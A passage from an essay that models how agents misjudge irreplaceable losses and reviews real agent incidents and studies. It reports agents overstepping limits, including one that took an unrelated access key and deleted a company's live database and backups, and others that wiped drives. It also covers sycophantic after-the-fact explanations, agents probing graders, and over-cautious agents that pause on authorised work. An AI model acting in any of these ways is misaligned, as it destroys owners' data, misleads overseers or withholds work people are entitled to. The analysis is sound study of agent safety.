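| Van firm | $40 | 0.2% | $40.01 | $84.64 |
| Neighbour's open truck | $20 | 1% | $20.05 | $243.19 |

The careless estimate ranks the three in the reverse of the correct order. The truck is cheap because nobody pays for a lid, a label or a locked door, and the helper's estimate assigns almost no value to them.

More options make this kind of mistake more likely. Suppose several options are equally good for the owner once everything is counted, but each has a one in ten chance of looking better than it is because of an omitted loss. An agent that chose at random would pick a misleading option 10% of the time, but one that chose the best-looking option would pick a misleading one whenever there was one, which would happen 27% of the time with three options and 96% with 30.

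This effect doesn't occur if the omitted losses are unrelated to how good the options look. Suppose the boxes that cost most to store are no more likely than the others to contain letters. A helper who ignores the risk to letters and throws out the most expensive box is then no more likely to destroy them than one who picks a box at random. The danger is greatest when safety costs money, as it does with the movers.

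Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy. The agent should combine each estimate with what it expected beforehand, which pulls extreme estimates back towards that expectation. A reader's comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* shows why this can change a decision. One of ten boxes is reliably labelled as holding 50 coins. The other nine hold 45 coins each, but random errors have changed their labels, and the highest is 60. Someone who trusts the labels will choose that box and get 45 coins instead of about 50.

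Another reader objects that it isn't obvious what to expect beforehand. This objection is especially serious for unpriced losses. If the helper bases her expectations on customers' claims against movers, and those claims list only market values, she will still value the letters at $5 however far she pulls her estimates towards the average.

### Every Friday for two years

Suppose a cleaning robot tidies the cupboard that holds the letters every Friday. Each tidying saves the owner $20 of work and has a 1% chance of destroying the letters. If the risks are independent, the letters survive a hundred Fridays with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The robot therefore has about a 63% chance of destroying them, in return for at most $2,000 of saved work. The owner in the example would pay about $13,200 to remove a risk that large, but the robot values the letters at $5, so it puts the two years'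 risk at just over $3.

People may not notice the danger for a long time. A robot this careless has a 37% chance of getting through all hundred Fridays without an accident, so a clean record is poor evidence that it is safe.

The risks don't always build up like this. If the only danger is that a shelf might be too weak to hold the box, and it holds on the first Friday, it will probably hold on the others too. The chance of losing the letters over two years might then be little more than 1%.

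The robot can also keep repeating an action if each repetition is worth its risk. If the weekly risk were 0.05%, its true cost would be about $11, less than the $20 of work saved. Over a hundred weeks, the letters would have about a 5% chance of being destroyed, an expected loss of about $1,100, and the owner would save nearly $2,000 of work. The robot needs no special rule for repeated risks if it counts the full loss each time, but the earlier example of the hundred boxes showed that a robot does need one if it ignores any risk below some threshold.

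### The damp wall

So far the letters have been safe as long as the agent did nothing. Now suppose they are in a cupboard against a damp wall and have a 2% chance of being ruined. Moving them would remove the risk but take the helper $20 worth of work. If she values the letters at $5, the benefit of moving them seems to be 10 cents, so she leaves them where they are. The true benefit is about $446, so leaving out irreplaceability has made her too passive, though it made the careless agent too bold.

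One formula covers both cases. Let *a* be the chance of losing the item if the agent acts, and *b* the chance if it doesn't. Let *g* be everything else the owner gains from the action, which is negative if the action costs her something. The agent should act if

g > (a − b) × (m + s)

The careless agent leaves out *s*, so it overrates the action by (a − b) × s. This amount is positive when acting is riskier for the item than doing nothing, which biases the agent towards boldness. It is negative when doing nothing is riskier, which biases the agent towards passivity. If the two are equally risky, leaving out *s* makes no difference, however precious the item is.

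An action may affect several items at once. The bias is then towards boldness only if

Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ) × sᵢ > 0

where the sum covers every item that either choice could endanger. Suppose a pipe is leaking inside a wall, and the owner's parents marked her height on that wall in pencil every birthday. Cutting into the wall has a 50% chance of destroying the marks, and their unpriced value is $3,000. Leaving the leak alone has a 20% chance of ruining the letters. Cutting therefore endangers $1,500 of unpriced value, and waiting endangers about $4,463. A helper who ignores unpriced value will be too reluctant to cut, even though cutting is the choice that might destroy something in front of her.

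With old possessions, acting may be riskier than leaving things alone. A box that has survived thirty years in a cupboard is unlikely to be ruined there next week, but it may be lost for good if the agent throws it out. This reasoning fails once conditions change, and such a change is often why people hire a helper. The flat may have been sold, the roof may be leaking, or a disk may have started clicking.

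### Three deletions

Real accidents with software agents can test part of this argument. On 7 February 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1441* (2026), the venture capitalist Nick Davidov asked Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for working with files on a user's computer, to organise his wife's desktop, and let it delete temporary Office files. By his account, quoted in NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack*, it "tried renaming" and deleted a folder containing 15 years of her photographs. Because it had deleted them with typed commands, the photographs weren't in the computer's bin, and ordinary recovery tools failed. Apple's support staff then told him about an iCloud feature that keeps deleted files for 30 days, and he got the photographs back.

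On 24 April the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking management software for car rental firms. The company's founder, Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was working in a staging environment, a test copy of the software, when it ran into a problem with login credentials. It found an access key in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at the hosting company Railway. The deletion took nine seconds and removed both the live data and its backups, which were stored on the same volume.

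At first, Crane could recover only a three-month-old backup. The next morning, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars that the rental firms had no record of. Crane spent the day helping those firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway had recovered the data by 27 April, as Crane confirmed in a post quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026), but this could not restore the time customers had lost on Saturday morning.

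The third accident left the most lasting damage. On 27 November 2025, Tassos M, a Greek photographer and graphic designer, was using Google's coding agent Antigravity to build a program for sorting photographs (The Register, *Google Antigravity vibe-codes user's entire drive out of existence*, 2025). He had turned on a mode that lets the agent run commands without asking. The agent deleted everything on his D: drive. He couldn't recover the files, but he had already copied most of them to another drive.

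In all three cases the agent could have waited at little risk, since temporary files, a project's cache and a login problem in a test copy can usually be left for a day. Acting put far more at risk than waiting did, so leaving out unpriced losses would have made each agent too bold, as the formula predicts.

But these cases can't show whether agents are too bold overall. People talk about an agent that wiped their drive, but if an agent never suggests a backup and the drive fails a month later, the owner blames the drive. A collection of accidents will therefore contain many wrongful actions and few wrongful omissions, however common each is.

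Other reports describe similar deletions. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) recounts how a Claude Code agent deleted the database of DataTalks.Club, a site that runs online courses, after trying to remove duplicates it had created by mistake. Amazon's cloud service restored the data within 24 hours. A forum post, *CRITICAL BUG* (2026), says that Antigravity irreversibly wiped another user's C: drive on 21 July 2026, but this is one person's unverified account.

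### Wrong price or wrong target?

An agent can destroy something precious because it undervalues the thing or because it doesn't realise that its command will affect it. Only the first mistake comes from leaving out irreplaceability. If an agent sees no chance that a command will affect the family photographs, it will put the expected loss at zero whether it values them at $5 or $22,314.

The PocketOS deletion looks more like the second mistake. A database that a company needs to serve its customers has a large and obvious commercial value, so even an agent that counted only the cost of rebuilding it would have refused to delete it if it had known what it was deleting. The family photographs are a better example of something with a low price and a high value, but Davidov describes their deletion as an accident during renaming.

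In the Antigravity case, too, the agent seems to have picked the wrong target. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1433* (2026) gives the agent's command, a Windows command to delete the whole D: drive without asking for confirmation. Nobody who wanted to clear one project's cache would have reason to wipe a whole drive. The command is evidence of what the agent did, but it doesn't establish why.

Both agents explained themselves when their users questioned them. Antigravity replied that the command appeared to have hit the drive instead of the project folder. Crane's agent wrote "I guessed instead of verifying" and listed the rules it had broken. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* points out that such systems generate text from patterns in their training data and the current conversation, and that agents can be sycophantic. An angry user who asks an agent why it broke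 its rules is likely to get an apology that lists the rules, whatever the cause was. The explanations may be right, but they are weak evidence of why the agents acted as they did.

Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, suggests that agents often don't know the difference between a live system and a test copy, or misunderstand it. This is plausible, but it is a general observation about agents, and Abdelwahab reports no test of this particular agent.

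A better way to find the cause would be to run one agent many times in a copy of the same system. Testers could make it plain in some runs that a command will delete a folder of family photographs, and make the command's target unclear in others. If the agent runs the command even when the target is plain, it is undervaluing the photographs or giving them no weight. If it destroys them only when the target is unclear, its problem is working out what its commands do.

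The two mistakes are connected, however, because an agent that leaves out unpriced losses has less reason to check whether its command has the right target. Suppose an agent thinks there is one chance in 10,000 that a command will hit the folder with the letters. If it counts the letters at their full value, the expected loss is about $2.23, so a check that costs a cent is well worth making. If it values them at $5, the expected loss is a twentieth of a cent, so it skips the check.

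### Noticing a risk and going ahead

In *AURA-Eval*, Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) came closer to separating the two mistakes. They cut off 157 records of agents using tools just before a risky decision, then altered details such as how many people the action would affect, whether anyone could review it, and how easily it could be reversed. They gave the resulting 1,249 cases to 20 models, which had to write their next thought and action. A panel of three AI judges rated the answers. In a separate check, a panel of five AI judges agreed with human raters about an action's safety 79% of the time.

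The models did much better when they could do what the user asked without causing harm. In these cases the leading models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, acted unsafely 5–7% of the time. When every way of doing the task was harmful, so that the models had to stop, ask or suggest something else, the rate was 27–40% for the leading models and 58–83% for the other general-purpose models, which anyone can download. Newer leading models have since come out.

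The models' written thoughts give some idea of why they went wrong. When no safe way to do the task existed, Claude Opus 4.6 acted unsafely in 32.1% of cases. In 16.6% of cases, about half of the unsafe ones, it had already identified the risk as a reason for concern. For the other four leading models, the share was between a quarter and two-fifths. In these cases the model may have given the loss too little weight. In the remaining unsafe cases it apparently missed the risk, and correcting its values would not fix that.

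These shares are rough, because human raters agreed on a thought's rating only about 64% of the time. A written thought may also leave out what led to the action, although the model wrote it before anyone accused it of wrongdoing. A model that recognises a risk and goes ahead may also be following orders. When Shang and colleagues removed the chance to review an action, models acted unsafely in 45 of 86 cases where they had acted safely before. In one case, several models first refused to send a file of customers' names, emails and phone numbers to a marketing agency without checking. The same models sent it when the user approved the file in advance as "standard marketing contact info" and said they would be unavailable.

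One example looks more like a misjudgment of value. A user asked an agent to shut down a computer at midnight, but a video-editing program was still open and a warning said that data would be lost. The agent noted the warning in its thought but put the user's request first and shut the computer down. In another version, which also had a warning about lost data, a database was partway through a transfer, and the agent waited. If the video was of someone's wedding, for example, it might have been harder to replace than either version suggests.

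Dangerous commands are rare in ordinary technical work. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of agent software and model on 12 tasks in running computer systems, such as recovering from a crash, with three attempts at each task. An AI judge flagged 27 of the 16,511 recorded commands, or about one in 600. Some of these were attempts to probe the software that graded the task, so the rate of destructive commands was even lower.

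Even at a rate of one in 600, an agent would have a 15% chance of producing at least one flagged command in every hundred, if each command carried that risk independently. In practice the flags may come from a few bad attempts, and a flag doesn't mean that anyone lost data. Gao and colleagues also found far more neglect than recklessness. The agents passed 91.5% of the checks on whether the system worked again, but only 80.9% of those on whether the repair would last and 38.9% of those on cleaning up afterwards. An agent that stops too soon can also cause data loss, if its repair fails at the next restart.

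### Paid to finish

Training and testing can make an agent bold, as can leaving out irreplaceability. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) argue in *Designing for Doubt* that developers train and test agents in ways that reward them for going ahead. Many tests score only whether the agent completed the task. An agent that correctly guesses a missing detail gets full marks, while one that stops to ask may run out of turns and get none. The paper cites Kapoor and colleagues, who found that some tests of web agents give a zero both to an agent that declines to act and to one that leaks a user's credit card details.

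Such a test leaves out the formula's *m* as well as its *s*. An agent trained on it learns that breaking a vase doesn't matter, whether the vase was bought at a supermarket or inherited from a grandmother. Mentioning an item's sentimental value in the agent's instructions might not help much if training has taught the agent to ignore all losses.

Rewards for completing tasks could also make an agent too passive about everything else. Suppose the owner tells a robot to clear the hall, and on the way it passes the damp cupboard where the letters are. Moving the letters would take time and earn no reward, so the robot might leave them to rot. The same robot might still be too bold within its task and throw out the wrong box in the hall.

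### The cost of holding back

A developer could try to correct a bold agent by making it treat everything as irreplaceable. Suppose an agent works for a thousand owners and can save each of them $20 by doing something that has a 1% chance of destroying that owner's box of papers. Twenty of the boxes contain letters like the mother's, and the rest contain old paper worth $5. The agent can't tell which boxes hold letters without asking.

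If the careless agent acts every time, the owners save $20,000 and bear expected losses of about $4,513, so they gain about $15,487. They would gain nothing from an agent that always refused. The careless agent is too bold in twenty cases, but refusing every time would be the better policy only if more than about 90 of the thousand boxes contained such letters.

Asking might be better than either. If the agent finds the twenty boxes and leaves them alone, the owners gain about $19,551, not counting the time they spend on its questions. That is $4,064 more than they gain if it always acts, so asking all thousand owners is worthwhile only if each question takes less than about $4 worth of an owner's time. A phone call during a meeting might exceed that, even if a text message doesn't. This also assumes that the owners read the question and know what is in the box.

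Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian found that some models were already too cautious. They tested seven models on 144 simulated tasks in personnel management and computer operations. In 120 of these, the agent lacked information, confirmation or permission and should have paused. In the other 24, it had everything it needed to proceed. With no special instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 paused in 61.7% of the first group but carried out only 29.2% of the second. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, paused in 50.8% of the first group and carried out 91.7% of the second.

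Telling the agents to be careful sometimes made this worse. With that instruction, GPT-4o paused in 83.3% of hazardous tasks, up from 53.3%, but the number of authorised tasks it carried out fell from 19 (79.2%) to one (4.2%). The exact percentages are unreliable with so few tasks, but a drop that large is unlikely to be chance. GPT-5.4-mini and two Gemini models did better on both kinds of task with the same instruction.

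A separate program that checked each action before it ran worked better. It looked for missing information, checked that earlier steps had succeeded, and used another model to check whether the user had given permission. With it, all seven models paused in 87.5–91% of hazardous tasks and carried out 75–92% of authorised ones. Developers can therefore make an agent cautious and still have it do most of its authorised work. But none of the program's checks covered what a loss would mean to anyone, so an owner who approved deleting "misc 2014" without remembering the manuscript would still lose it.

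Shang and colleagues found far fewer needless refusals. When a safe way to do the task existed, flat refusals made up no more than 3% of the safe answers from any of the leading models. Different scoring may explain the gap. Shang and colleagues didn't count an unnecessary question as a refusal, while Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian counted a task as a success only if the agent carried it out. An agent that kept asking for permission it already had would do well on the first measure and badly on the second.

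An agent that is too cautious to delete anything will hoard. At $1 a month for each box, keeping 400 boxes costs the owner $4,800 a year, and she may not be able to find the letters among them. Hoarding can also destroy the things it is meant to protect. If an agent refuses to delete anything from a full disk, the owner's phone may stop backing up her new photographs, and she will lose the only copies if she then drops the phone in a lake. Cook and Graham worried that full compensation would lead people to spend too much money on safety, but here the excess caution leads to the loss of the photographs themselves.

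An agent may also prefer to leave things as they are just because they are that way now, which is called status quo bias. Suppose the helper hesitates to spend $20 worth of work moving the letters away from the damp wall. She can check her reasoning by imagining that they are already in the dry cupboard and asking whether she would move them to the damp wall to save the owner $20. If she wouldn't, she has no reason to leave them there now, apart from any risk in the move itself. Cohen's conservatism doesn't support leaving them there either, because he wanted to keep valuable things and the letters need to be moved to preserve them.

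Developers can often make an agent's mistakes less harmful without making the agent more timid. When Cursor deleted the PocketOS data, Railway's website gave users 48 hours to undo such a deletion, but the route the agent used had no delay. Railway has since added one. After the DataTalks.Club deletion, the club's founder made more backups, tested daily that they worked, and turned on deletion protection, but didn't change the agent.

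Suppose a delay like Railway's lets the owner rescue her letters 19 times out of 20. A 1% risk of deleting them then costs her about $11 instead of $223, so an action that saves her $20 becomes worthwhile. The agent can go ahead without knowing what the letters mean to her, as long as she would notice within two days that they were gone.
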